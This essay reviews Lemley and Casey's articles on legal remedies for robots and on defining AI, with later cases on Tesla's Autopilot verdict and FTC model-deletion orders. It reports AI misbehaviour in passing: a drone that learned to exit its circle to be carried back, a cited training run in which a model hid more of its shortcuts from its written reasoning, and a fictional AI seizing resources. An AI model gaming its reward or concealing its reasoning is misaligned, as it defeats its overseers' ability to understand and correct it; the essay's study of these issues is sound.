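# Lemley and Casey on legal remedies for robots and the legal definition of AI

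## The two articles and the legal ideas behind them

*Remedies for Robots* (2019) and *You Might Be a Robot* (2020) are American law review articles by Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey on how the law should deal with robots and artificial intelligence. A remedy is what a court gives the winner of a case, such as money or an order to the loser. In the first article, Lemley and Casey ask what remedies a court can usefully give once an autonomous system has caused harm. In the second, they ask how a law can define a robot, and they conclude that laws should mostly avoid defining one.

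When they wrote the papers, Lemley was a professor at Stanford Law School and a partner in the law firm Durie Tangri. Casey was a lecturer in law at Stanford and a legal fellow at its Center for Automotive Research, which may explain why so many of their examples are cars. They were scheduled to present the remedies paper on 13 April 2018 at We Robot, a yearly conference on robot law and policy. The agenda, Stanford Law School's *We Robot 2018* (2018), lists it in a "lightning round" with three other papers. Lemley co-chaired the conference that year and, according to the blog post *Deception* (2018), kept asking the speakers why robots are different. Stanford Law School's *Scholarship and Publications* dates the draft to 31 July 2018, and the University of Chicago Law Review published the final version in 2019. The draft of the definitions paper is dated 1 February 2019. Insurance Journal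 had discussed it by March, in *How Laws Will Tell Humans From Robots Is No Joke* (2019), and the Cornell Law Review published it in January 2020.

Lemley and Casey use "robot" to mean any hardware or software system that behaves intelligently, including AI with no body. With some hesitation, they extend the term to statistical tools such as COMPAS, which estimates the risk that a person will commit crimes.

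### What the winner of a case gets

Most legal writing about AI deals with substantive law, the rules that decide who wins. These rules determine, for example, whether the maker of a self-driving car owes anything to a pedestrian the car hit. If a court finds that it does, remedies law then applies. Courts use much the same remedies across legal subjects, whether the case involves a car crash, a stolen trade secret or a discriminatory hiring program. Lemley and Casey chose to study remedies because scholars of robots and the law had paid them comparatively little attention, and because a right has no practical effect without a remedy.

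The most familiar remedy is compensatory damages, money meant to put the injured person where they would have been without the wrong. Douglas Laycock, whose textbook on remedies the article follows, calls this restoring the plaintiff's "rightful position". Other remedies focus on the defendant. Disgorgement is an order to give up the gains made from a wrong. Someone who profits from infringing a copyright may have to hand those profits to the owner, even if the owner would never have earned them, because courts would rather give the owner a windfall than let the infringer keep the money. Punitive damages go beyond compensation to punish and deter, and to show the public what a society will not tolerate.

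An injunction is a more direct remedy, a court order to do something or, more commonly, to stop doing something. Anyone who disobeys it risks penalties for contempt of court. Courts usually issue injunctions to prevent a harm or to end one that is still going on.

These purposes overlap in practice. A company that expects to pay compensation for every injury has a reason to prevent injuries, so compensation also deters harm. Economists call this cost internalization, which means making whoever causes a harm bear its cost, so that they consider it when making decisions.

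Whether a defendant has to pay at all usually depends on fault. Under negligence, the ordinary rule for accidents, only those who failed to take reasonable care are liable. Under strict liability a defendant pays for the harm it caused, whether or not it took reasonable care. Judges and economists often express reasonable care through the Hand formula, after Judge Learned Hand, who set it out in a dispute over a runaway barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A precaution was required if its cost B is less than the probability of harm P times the loss L:

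B < P × L

Suppose that a better sensor would prevent a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $500,000 injury. The expected loss is $500. If the sensor costs $200, leaving it out is negligent; if it costs $800, leaving it out is reasonable and the victim gets nothing. Under strict liability the victim recovers either way. The company still has a reason to buy the $200 sensor and skip the $800 one, but now it does the sum itself, where under negligence a court would check it afterwards. That shift matters to Lemley and Casey, who look forward to robots that do such sums well. (They write at one point that an ideal robot would do harm only when B < PL. The sign seems to be the wrong way round, since harm is the cheaper course when the precaution costs more than the loss it would prevent.)

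### How robots cause harm

How a robot goes wrong depends partly on how its engineers built it. For much of AI's history, engineers wrote the rules by hand. Lemley and Casey's example is the rule that if something is a dog, it has four legs. Anyone can read such a rule and predict what a machine will do with it, but the rule fails for a three-legged dog. Such exceptions hardly matter in a warehouse, because programmers can foresee most of what will happen on a smooth, closed floor. On a busy street, a robot would need an almost endless list of rules.

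With machine learning, engineers specify a goal instead. The system trains on examples and adjusts its own instructions to get closer to that goal. It can then handle situations that nobody listed in advance, but the engineers have less control over it. They may find the finished system hard to predict or repair, and sometimes they cannot work out why it did what it did.

Lemley and Casey sort the resulting harms into six kinds. Some are *unavoidable* even when every part works, as when a person steps into the road too close to a self-driving car for any brakes to stop it in time. *Deliberate least-cost* harms occur when there is time to react but every course carries some risk to somebody. The famous example is the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one. Lemley and Casey expect robots to face such dilemmas rarely. They are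 more interested in how much room a car leaves for cyclists on one side and for other cars on the other, a choice that has little effect on one trip but a considerable effect across a whole fleet.

*Defect-driven* harms come from bugs, broken parts or careless design. One lawsuit alleged that a robot at a Michigan car parts factory had left its own section, entered a technician's work area and crushed her head. *Misuse* harms come from what people do with a robot. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users who talked to it. Hundreds of them sent it racist and misogynistic remarks, and Microsoft shut it down after sixteen hours.

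The best example in the article is a near miss involving an *unforeseen* harm. In the 1990s, researchers used data from 78 hospitals to train systems to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One system learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern was real, but only because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had used the rule to decide who could safely go home, it would have denied asthma patients the care that lowered their risk. The model was simple enough for the researchers to find the rule and correct it in time, but Lemley and Casey doubt that designers of more complex systems will always be able to do the same.

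The last type is *systemic* harm, which falls on whole groups through biased data or design choices. Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, analysed two billion car insurance quotes and found that a poor credit score often raised the price more than bad driving did, so people with clean driving records and poor credit could pay much more than dangerous drivers with good credit.

The six categories overlap. A footnote concedes that one could call a chatbot's design defective if strangers can so easily turn it into a bigot, which would put Tay in the same category as the factory robot. The choice of category hardly matters for the law of remedies. It matters more that often nobody did anything a court would call wrongful, as with the owner of the car that could not stop in time and the researchers with their pneumonia data. In such cases there is little to blame or punish anyone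 for.

### Bans and prices

*Remedies for Robots* bases its main argument on an old disagreement about what a law is. On the normative view, a law forbids conduct. The state would stop the wrongdoer if it could, and a remedy is the next best thing. On the economic view, a law sets a price on conduct rather than forbidding it, and anyone willing to pay may go ahead. Damages are then a business cost that the defendant should take into account but need not always avoid.

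Lemley and Casey explain the difference with a red traffic light. On the normative view, the light means that no one may cross, and the fine exists because the police cannot watch every junction. On the economic view, the light means that crossing carries some chance of a fine and a higher chance of a crash, and the driver may decide whether crossing is worth it.

Human drivers seldom have to choose between these views. Most stop at a red light without knowing how much they do so out of respect for the law and how much out of fear of a ticket. A programmer has to choose, because the instruction must be definite enough to write in code. It can be written as a rule, such as "IF the light is red, THEN do not enter the junction." In a system that weighs probabilities, an infinite penalty for entering on red has the same effect, since no benefit can outweigh it. Either way, the size of the fine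 does not affect what the car does. Lemley and Casey compare this kind of encoding to an injunction.

The economic view becomes a finite weight. The car adds up what crossing is likely to cost and compares the total with what it stands to gain. Write G for the gain, F for the fine, q for the chance of getting it, D for the damage in a crash and r for the added chance of a crash. The car crosses when

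G > qF + rD

In an invented example, running a red light carries a 1-in-50 chance of a $300 fine and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $1 million crash. The expected cost is $6 plus $10, or $16. If the passenger would gain $5 worth of time, the car waits. If the passenger is about to miss a flight and would gain $40, the car runs the light. Under the ban, it waits in both cases, and many people would prefer that.

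They might change their minds if a truck were bearing down on the waiting car. If staying put carries a 1 percent chance of a $5 million loss, crossing now avoids an expected loss of $50,000 at a cost of $16. A car that works by weights gets out of the way, even if the risk from cross traffic is somewhat higher than before, while a car under an absolute ban stays where it is. Lemley and Casey point out that people read exceptions into nearly every rule, even the commandment against killing. Programmers can write exceptions into the code too, but only those they have thought of, which is the same problem as with the three-legged dog. Engineers also struggle to predict how a fixed ban will interact with the rules a system has learned for itself.

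For these reasons Lemley and Casey expect that most robots will treat legal penalties as costs and that outright bans will seldom make sense. This leads them to the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes in *The Path of the Law* (1897). Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law and nothing else to look at it as a bad man would, someone who cares only about the material consequences of an act. He meant this as a way of seeing the law clearly, and he knew that most people do not live like that. The article gives an example from Ohio, where a court considered a new statute that widened what a victim's family could recover after a fatal motorcycle accident. The court reasoned that the defendant could not have been expected to behave differently because of the change. Companies come closer to the bad man, since no one can put a corporation in jail and it may treat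 even a penalty meant to stop it as an expense. Lemley and Casey argue that the description becomes literally true of robots, because a robot obeys the law only when breaking it would cost more, unless someone programs it otherwise.

The choice between a ban and a price is less stark than Lemley and Casey suggest. Later in the same article, they imagine a court order requiring a car to stop whenever the chance of a pedestrian stepping into its path exceeds 0.2 percent. That order is a ban triggered by a probability. A designer could treat red lights the same way, setting a hard limit on risk and letting the car weigh its options freely below that limit. So the claim that robots will be bad men "by definition" is too strong, because it depends on what designers choose to build.

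Comparing a robot to Holmes's bad man also overstates how responsive the robot is to the courts. The bad man watches what the courts do and changes his behavior when the fine goes up. But if a judge doubles the damages for running a red light, a self-driving car will drive exactly as it did before until somebody changes its weights.

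## Who pays for the harm, and whether damages can deter a machine

Damages give people a reason to change a robot's weights only if those people expect to pay. A robot has no money of its own, so a person or a company must pay, and Lemley and Casey expect long disputes over which one.

### Dividing the responsibility

It is sometimes easy to tell who should pay. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, a single company had arguably designed, trained and operated the car. More often, several companies are involved. Lemley and Casey imagine a self-flying passenger drone that injures someone. If the design was defective, the designer may have to pay. If another firm later modified the software in a way the manufacturer never intended, the law commonly shifts responsibility away from the manufacturer. Responsibility is even harder to assign if some of the code is open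 source.

Courts have long sorted out claims between suppliers who blame each other for a faulty product. Systems that keep learning after the sale make this harder. They pick up behavior from data that the designer may not have chosen and the owner may not understand, and nobody may ever find out whose contribution caused the harm. Some people who build or run these systems will also be too poor to pay. Lemley and Casey expect such cases to become more common as AI gets easier to make, and in those cases they would look further up the supply chain to the manufacturer.

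Uncertainty about who pays affects deterrence as well as compensation. A company that expects someone else to pay will ignore the cost of the harm, and one that wrongly fears liability will spend too much on precautions.

### How a penalty reaches the code

Damages can change what a robot does only if a company expects to be liable, knows roughly what harm its robots may do, and cares enough about the cost to have engineers account for it. Lemley and Casey doubt that companies will reliably meet these conditions.

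To know the cost, a company has to list what could go wrong, estimate how likely each outcome is in each situation, and predict what a jury would award. Juries disagree widely about what an injury is worth, and when the article appeared, almost nobody knew how they would react to a machine whose decisions no one could explain.

A company that knows the cost may still have stronger reasons to ignore it. If a carmaker announced that its cars would kill the driver rather than run over a pedestrian, the lost sales might far exceed any savings in damages. Another company may accept some injuries to be first in a market. Within a company, programmers may also see no reason to think about the law, and they may resent lawyers who interfere with their designs.

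Many robots pursue goals unrelated to money. A parole algorithm may minimize the number of released prisoners who commit new crimes, and a surgical robot may maximize the success of the operation. Before damages can affect such a system, an engineer has to express injuries and the system's goal in the same unit. Even then, a heavy penalty for harm may perversely lead a learning system to drop a better method it has discovered because that method occasionally causes harm.

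Lemley and Casey conclude that deterrence depends entirely on the robot's code, and that no penalty, however large, will deter a robot programmed to be indifferent to money. This goes too far, because a company facing large awards can keep its cars off icy roads, put a human supervisor in charge or stop selling the product, all without writing a dollar figure into the code.

### Harms that go undetected

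Disgorgement of gains also works differently on machines. People seem to mind losing everything they gained, sometimes more than paying a larger sum in damages. For a profit-maximizing program, either would matter only because it makes the act unprofitable. Disgorgement's practical advantage is that a court can work out the gain afterwards, so nobody has to predict the harm in advance. It suits conduct that the law aims to stop altogether, such as stealing trade secrets, but makes little sense when a car hits a pedestrian, because nobody profits from the collision.

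Disgorgement deters a purely calculating defendant only if every wrong is detected. A defendant who gains $100,000 from each wrong and is caught one time in four keeps $75,000 on average. Lemley and Casey expect some companies to hide what their robots do, as Volkswagen hid its cheating on diesel emissions tests for years. Conspiracies of that size often fail because so many people know about them, but a robotics firm may need fewer people to keep the secret. In other cases the company itself may not know about the wrong. For example, bias in a parole algorithm may show up only in statistics about thousands of prisoners.

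Economists, notably Gary Becker, have proposed raising the penalty as the chance of detection falls. If H is the harm, q the chance of detection and A the award, the right award satisfies

q × A = H, so A = H / q

Suppose that a robot will do $100,000 of harm unless its maker prevents it, and that victims trace such harms to the maker one time in four. If courts award only compensation, the maker expects to pay $25,000 and will not spend $60,000 on prevention. An award of $400,000 raises the expected payment to $100,000, the same as the harm. Formally, $300,000 of that award would be punitive damages, but its purpose is to make up for the cases nobody traced.

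If an angry jury doubles the award to $800,000, the expected payment becomes $200,000. The company would then spend $150,000 to prevent an expected harm of $100,000, or give up an activity worth $150,000. Lemley and Casey therefore warn that a robot that calculates costs accurately will make bad decisions once its data include punitive damages above those costs.

Lemley and Casey think that Becker's approach, which makes up for a low chance of punishment with a harsher penalty, suits robots better than people. A 10 percent chance of ten years in prison may deter as well as the certainty of one year, but it is unfair to the few who serve the ten years. Few people would mind that unfairness if it fell on a robot.

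The weak point is q, the share of harms that come to light. No one has a good estimate of it, especially for a new technology, and the defendant can change it. If the company in the example hides its records so well that only one harm in ten is detected, the expected cost of a $400,000 award drops to $40,000. Larger awards also give the company more reason to hide its records.

### Juries and the price of a life

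A car that weighs risks needs some figure, or an equivalent, for the harm of killing a person. Courts and governments already use such figures, but inconsistently. Lemley and Casey cite American agencies that value a life at roughly $6 million to $9 million, while awards for wrongful death are typically a fraction of that. A robotics company, unlike a human driver, may have to write its figure down, and a victim's lawyers may then obtain it before trial and show it to the jury.

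Juries tend to punish companies for this kind of calculation, even though economists recommend it. The article cites the Ford Pinto controversy, in which internal memos that seemed to weigh lives against business considerations horrified jurors. With robots, this could become circular. A company puts a value on life so that its car will drive with the right amount of care, a jury punishes the company for doing so, and the company adds the expected punishment to its calculation, which makes the calculation wrong. The company may also decide it is safer not to record the value it put on life.

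Lemley and Casey suggest limiting the remedies that juries can order against robots, and in some cases taking the decision away from juries. They would raise the compensation where ordinary damages undervalue a victim's pain, instead of adding a punishment.

### Fault and its alternatives

More broadly, Lemley and Casey propose that courts spend less effort on moral blame and more on making someone pay for the harm. Strict liability does this directly. In another example, a robot has a 4 percent chance of causing a $1 million injury, so the expected loss is $40,000. A precaution would remove the risk completely.

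| Cost of the precaution | What a cost-minimizing company does under either rule | Who bears any loss under negligence | Who bears any loss under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | Takes it | Nobody, as no injury occurs | Nobody, as no injury occurs |
| $50,000 | Leaves it out | The victim | The company |

As with the sensor, the efficient precaution is the same under both rules, and only the person who bears the loss may differ. But under strict liability, the price of the company's product rises to reflect the harm, and the company has a continuing reason to look for a precaution that costs less than $40,000.

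Strict liability also requires courts to know less, since they only have to establish who caused the injury and what it cost. To decide whether a company was negligent, a court has to estimate the probability of the injury, which may be little better than guesswork for a system that learned its own rules. If the court put the probability at 2 percent, it would calculate an expected loss of $20,000, and a company that had left out the $30,000 precaution would escape liability.

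Causation is hard to establish when robots share the road with people. In most of the collisions that Lemley and Casey had read about, a human driver ran into a self-driving car, often because the car had done something legal but unexpected, such as stopping completely at a junction. If the manufacturer paid for all of these collisions, human drivers would have less reason to be careful, and the manufacturer would pay for accidents it could not prevent. Lemley and Casey would therefore keep comparative negligence for human drivers, which divides a loss according to each side's fault. Courts would then have to decide some of the questions of fault that strict liability was supposed to avoid, although recordings from the car should make this easier.

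The article also suggests comparing robots with others of their type. Ordinary negligence law compares people with other people, who improve slowly if at all. If enough drivers texted at the wheel, juries might come to see it as being as acceptable as adjusting the radio. A robot that was much safer than its peers could be protected from liability, while one that lagged behind could be liable for its accidents or even be taken off the market. The test would work badly if every robot in an industry were dangerous, unless the law also compared robots with human drivers, which the article allows for.

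Some scholars would limit manufacturers' liability. Ryan Abbott argues that computers should be subject to negligence rather than strict liability. Mark Geistfeld would go further and deny liability for crashes of self-driving cars that are safer than the human standard, unless the car was defective or hacked. Lemley and Casey object that injured people would then have no remedy. Still, there is a good reason to limit liability. If a robot's maker pays for every accident while a human driver pays only for careless ones, the robot has an extra cost even when it drives more safely, and people may keep driving themselves for longer.

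Yavar Bathaee opposes strict liability because, with a self-learning system, it may be impossible to know who is to blame. A company cannot correct a mistake that nobody can find, but it can decide whether a product that does such harm is worth selling, and strict liability gives it a reason to make that judgment.

Victims might also receive compensation without going to court. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin propose no-fault compensation for accidents once self-driving vehicles make up enough of the market, and Lemley and Casey consider a regulatory scheme or wider social insurance. A taxpayer-funded scheme, like the one New Zealand uses for medical injuries, compensates victims but gives manufacturers no financial reason to prevent accidents. To deter harm, a scheme would have to charge each company more when its robots did more harm.

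Mulligan (2018) argues in *Revenge against Robots* that victims want satisfaction, the restoration of their standing in relation to the person who hurt them. A compensation fund would leave this out too. She imagines a society in which the state or a charity promptly pays an injured pedestrian in full, while the driver doesn't even face a higher insurance premium. The pedestrian may still feel wronged. If an autonomous robot did the harm, she argues, victims may need to see it punished. Lemley and Casey accept that punishing the robot may help victims, but they think it socially wasteful and compare it to kicking a puppy that cannot understand why.

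Some of the psychology that Mulligan cites weakens the case for punishing robots. One study found that revenge satisfied people when wrongdoers recognized that they were suffering because of what they had done, and a robot probably could not recognize this in a way that would satisfy anyone. Another found that revenge can keep people thinking about the wrong for longer. Mulligan also points out that a public judgment can satisfy people by itself, as when Taylor Swift sued a radio host for groping her and won a symbolic dollar. A court could do the same in a robot case by stating publicly who was responsible and awarding no more than the cost of the harm.

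### The verdict against Tesla

A lawsuit over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, has since tested several of these ideas. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that helps steer and control speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

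Tesla had argued that McGee deserved all the blame, and the jury gave him 67 percent of it. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) warned that blaming the driver may not work with juries. The verdict shows that a jury can divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer, but it is weaker evidence about fully self-driving cars, because McGee was still supposed to be driving. It also shows how hard awards are to predict, since Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

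The punitive award fits the detection formula poorly. Tesla's total bill is nearly six times its share of the compensation, a multiple the formula would justify if only about one such harm in six came to light. There is no sign that the jury reasoned this way, and a fatal crash is hard to hide, though its causes are easier to conceal. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations after a researcher recovered crash data that it had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

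The case also doesn't confirm that juries punish companies for putting a price on life. In Electrek's account, the jurors saw internal evidence and compared Tesla's marketing of Autopilot with what the system did. They were judging the conduct of people at a company, and blaming people makes more sense than blaming a machine.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Part of the dispute is over how to apply Florida's limit on punitive damages, which is three times compensatory damages. Bloom applied it to the full compensation of $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), a brief from business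 groups, applies it only to Tesla's share, which would lower the limit to $127.7 million. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla should pay no punitive damages because it did nothing reprehensible.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes an over-deterrence argument much like Lemley and Casey's. The plaintiffs said that the car should have restricted where Autopilot worked, watched the driver with a camera and braked for hazards outside its lane. The Chamber replies that these features were not standard in 2019, and that Tesla might have reduced its liability by leaving out driver assistance. Manufacturers could react that way, but they could also keep driver assistance and add the missing safeguards. The Chamber names no manufacturer that has withdrawn a feature because of the verdict.

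Tesla's defense that it met industry standards resembles the article's comparison with peer systems. The two tests differ, though, because a car can have all the usual features and still injure more people than its competitors do.

### Legislation and Lemley's later work

Florida's Senate Bill 1616 would have restricted the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee on 13 March 2026, though its sponsor can file it again, according to Electrek. In June the Florida Supreme Court made it easier for punitive claims in general to reach a jury. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's summary of the ruling, *Perlmutter v. Federal Insurance Co*, judges may not weigh the evidence when a plaintiff asks to add such a claim, and the requirement of "clear and convincing" evidence applies only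 at trial.

The European Union has moved partway towards liability without fault. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove carelessness, but they do have to prove a defect, so the directive does not make companies pay for all the harm their robots cause. In complex cases, courts can presume a defect under certain conditions. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people prove claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

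Lemley returned to liability with Peter Henderson and Tatsunori Hashimoto in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023). They consider language models whose output defames someone, helps with a crime or contributes to a death. They oppose blanket immunity for AI but find many obstacles to holding companies liable under American law. One is Section 230, the statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Whether it protects the maker of a language model depends on technical details of the model's design, so court rulings on the question also give companies a reason to prefer some designs over others.

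## Ordering a system to be changed, retrained or shut down

Damages let a company pay for the harm and leave its robot as it is. A court that wants the robot to behave differently can order a change, but *Remedies for Robots* opens with a story that shows how such an order might go wrong. Engineers were training a self-flying drone to stay inside a circle and head for its center. They rewarded successful flights, and the drone steadily improved. Then it began to turn away from the center and leave the circle when it came near the edge. The engineers took a long time to find the cause. Whenever the drone had left the circle in earlier tests, they had switched it off, and someone had carried it back inside to start again. The drone had therefore learned that flying out was the best way to reach the center from near the edge.

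Lemley and Casey took the story from a talk at a Stanford conference in 2014. They point out that the drone did exactly what its engineers had told it to. The engineers wanted it to reach the center without anyone's help, but they never specified that because they hadn't imagined it might get there any other way. A judge who ordered the company only to make the drone head for the center would have left out the same requirement.

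### Exceptions and loopholes

A robot will follow a court order every time once someone has translated it into code, whereas people and companies sometimes disobey even when the penalties are severe. This reliability makes injunctions better suited to robots than to people only if the order is right in every situation the robot meets.

Courts can count on people to use some common sense. If a judge forbids a landowner to cut lumber and the landowner takes down one rotten tree that is about to fall on the neighbor's house, no court will punish him for contempt. Drivers likewise understand that they may cross a double yellow line to avoid a child. For a self-driving car, someone has to write that exception down and decide whether it also covers adults, dogs, deer and squirrels. Crossing into oncoming traffic for a squirrel makes sense only if a head-on collision is very unlikely. The obvious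 solution is to give each outcome a weight, but that requires the court to put a value on harms, as it does when it awards damages.

The order also has to rule out unacceptable ways of obeying it. Lemley and Casey cite an extreme example from the blogger Tim Urban, who imagined an AI called Turry that makes greeting cards and takes over the world's resources to make more. They hope programmers will learn to phrase instructions carefully, but they expect less of judges, who know less about software. American courts have been reluctant to tell companies how to design their products, and Lemley and Casey think this caution is wise while robotics is young.

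### Whether anyone can comply

A court order against a robot is an order for a person or company to change it. The defendant will often be the owner, such as a police department that uses a discriminatory program. Most owners lack the skill to alter the code, and some also lack the right. A court may only be able to tell them to ask the supplier for a change, or to stop using the robot until it complies.

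Even the developer may struggle to comply with an order to change a system. If programmers wrote a parole program's rules by hand, an expert can check whether it uses race and take it out, but a learning system may have no such rule to delete. If a developer sets it to predict reoffending without using race, it may rely on a substitute, such as the street where a prisoner grew up in a segregated neighborhood. Lemley and Casey distinguish this from a system that uses family poverty when poverty really explains the difference between two groups. An order not to use race "or any substitute for it" would require the developer to tell these cases apart, which is hard because many facts about a person correlate with race.

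A court could instead control what the system learns from, or order the company to scrap it and train a new one. But the drone's engineers controlled its training completely and still taught it something they did not intend, so this approach has limits.

### Side effects of a successful order

Some orders do harm even when the company carries them out perfectly. Lemley and Casey's best example concerns programs that help judges decide whom to release before trial. Men reoffend more often than women. A court would probably forbid a program from using this fact, because that would treat people differently by gender. But a program that ignores gender overestimates the risk that women pose.

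Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 percent of defendants are men, that 40 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women would reoffend, and that nothing else distinguishes them. A program that cannot use gender gives everyone the average risk:

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%

If judges release only people with a risk below 30 percent, they will now detain all the women, although the women's real risk is 20 percent. The men stay in jail either way. A judge might still prefer this outcome to official discrimination by gender, and Lemley and Casey accept that a society may choose a less accurate program on principle. But the judge should know that women will be worse off. An order that required the program to be equally accurate about men and women would have the opposite effect, because here the program could comply only by using gender.

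Similarly, if a court sets an infinite penalty for hitting a pedestrian, a car may keep to crowded freeways to avoid a tiny risk on ordinary streets, making traffic jams worse. Developers can cause such side effects even when no court is involved. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small Google training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. In that run, the share of its shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

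Lemley and Casey also worry that courts will be stricter with new systems than with old ones. If a court stops a flawed program for predicting crime, many police officers will still act on hunches, some of them racist, that may be worse than the program.

### The 0.2 percent order

American courts cannot avoid these difficulties by ordering the company not to hit pedestrians and leaving the rest to its engineers. Federal procedure requires an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must do, and appeals courts have overturned orders that merely told a defendant not to discriminate or not to break a pollution law. Lemley and Casey therefore suggest that a judge might order that a car stop if the chance that a pedestrian is about to enter the junction exceeds 0.2 percent.

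A chance of 0.2 percent is 1 in 500. If the car's estimates are accurate, then at that threshold 499 of every 500 stops will prove unnecessary. This sounds wasteful, but it may be a bargain. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the pedestrians who step out would die if the car did not stop, and that the court values a life at $8 million. Each stop at the threshold then avoids an expected loss of

0.002 × 0.01 × $8,000,000 = $160

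If a stop costs $1 in lost time and added risk of a rear-end collision, the order is far too lenient, because at a chance of 0.1 percent it lets the car drive on even though stopping would avoid an expected loss of $80. With a truck close behind, a stop might cost much more than $160, and the order would be too strict. To choose a sensible threshold, the judge has to compare costs and risks, as under the Hand formula.

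The order also relies on the car's own estimate. A company could adjust the software to report lower probabilities, so that the car stops less often while still obeying the order. To catch this, the court would need an expert to compare the estimates with what pedestrians later did. That comparison takes a lot of data when the event happens once in 500 cases.

### Results, time and updates

Lemley and Casey advise judges to order a company to achieve a result rather than write particular code, so that its engineers are free to find a method that does not cause other problems. The 0.2 percent order only partly follows this advice, because it prescribes how the car must react. A limit on collisions per million miles would be closer to an order about results and specific enough to enforce, but the court would learn of a violation only after people had been hurt.

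Lemley and Casey would also give companies time to comply, because engineers who rush tend to write bad code, and a hasty repair may be more dangerous than the original fault. The robot may keep doing harm while the repair is tested, so a court could limit where it operates in the meantime or make the company pay for injuries.

Judges have some experience with orders this complex. When American courts tried to reform prisons and school districts, general orders often failed, so judges replaced them with more detailed ones and appointed outside experts to supervise. Lemley and Casey can imagine a judge adjusting an algorithm in the same way, but they note that lawyers regard the prison and school injunctions as among the most problematic.

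An injunction against a defective product such as a toaster usually stops only future sales, but a company can change robots it has already sold by sending them new software, as Tesla does with its cars. In a patent dispute between TiVo and EchoStar, a court ordered the removal of infringing features from devices already in use. The people who own those devices are usually not part of the lawsuit, so their property may work differently or stop working without giving them a chance to object. This raises a question of due process, the principle that the state must follow a fair procedure before it takes someone's property.

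### The robot death penalty

If a robot causes unjustified harm and nobody can correct its behavior, a court might order the company to shut it down. Lemley and Casey call this the robot death penalty. It would apply to every robot that runs the same code, because destroying one car would be pointless if thousands of identical ones stayed on the road. If the cars in a fleet learn from one another, all of them might have to be shut down unless engineers could isolate what had gone wrong.

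Lemley and Casey think courts can probably order a system to be changed, retrained or shut down even if its owner objects. Courts already order pets killed if they repeatedly attack others, and they can shut down unreasonably dangerous machines. One court ordered a robot called Walter Ego beheaded. Companies also withdraw their own products, as Microsoft did with Tay, so courts may seldom need to step in.

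Lemley and Casey would still order a shutdown only rarely. A system that has learned in an unusual way may do some things badly and others unusually well, for related reasons, and a shutdown destroys both abilities and faults. They would require strong evidence that the system does more harm than good and that no milder remedy would work. One milder remedy is to return to a version of the code from before the trouble began and retrain it differently.

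This caution fits badly with the article's idea that the law might shut down the worst 10 percent of robots in a category every year. That would make the penalty routine. Because some robots will always rank in the bottom tenth, it would also remove good robots once an industry had become safe.

The article also uses "shutting down" in two senses. Lemley and Casey say they mean destroying all the underlying code, yet they also recommend shutdown because engineers can then test the robot safely and find out what went wrong, which they cannot do if the code no longer exists. Courts would do better to treat withdrawal and destruction as separate remedies and order withdrawal first, with a copy of the code kept for study.

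Due process limits what a court can do to robots that customers have bought. A court can more easily order an update that owners are free to refuse, and the company can probably stop supporting the product. Lemley and Casey think that a supposed upgrade designed to make the robot useless would go too far. They also think the law may one day give some robots rights, including a right not to be shut down without due process.

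### Deleting models in practice

American regulators soon began to order something similar. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, issued its first such order in 2019, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). That order required Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms derived even partly from illegally collected data about Facebook users. In January 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, agreed to destroy within ninety days the models it had built with improperly obtained user data. The reason for such orders, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, is that a model is partly a product of its data, so a company that deleted only the photos would keep much of what it had gained from them.

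These orders show that an agency can require a company to destroy a model by a deadline. They are only similar to the robot death penalty, because the FTC objected to how the companies had obtained the data, regardless of what the models did afterwards. The remedy is closer to disgorgement, and lawyers often call it "algorithmic disgorgement". The orders also applied to the companies that built the models, so they did not settle what a court may do to customers who own copies.

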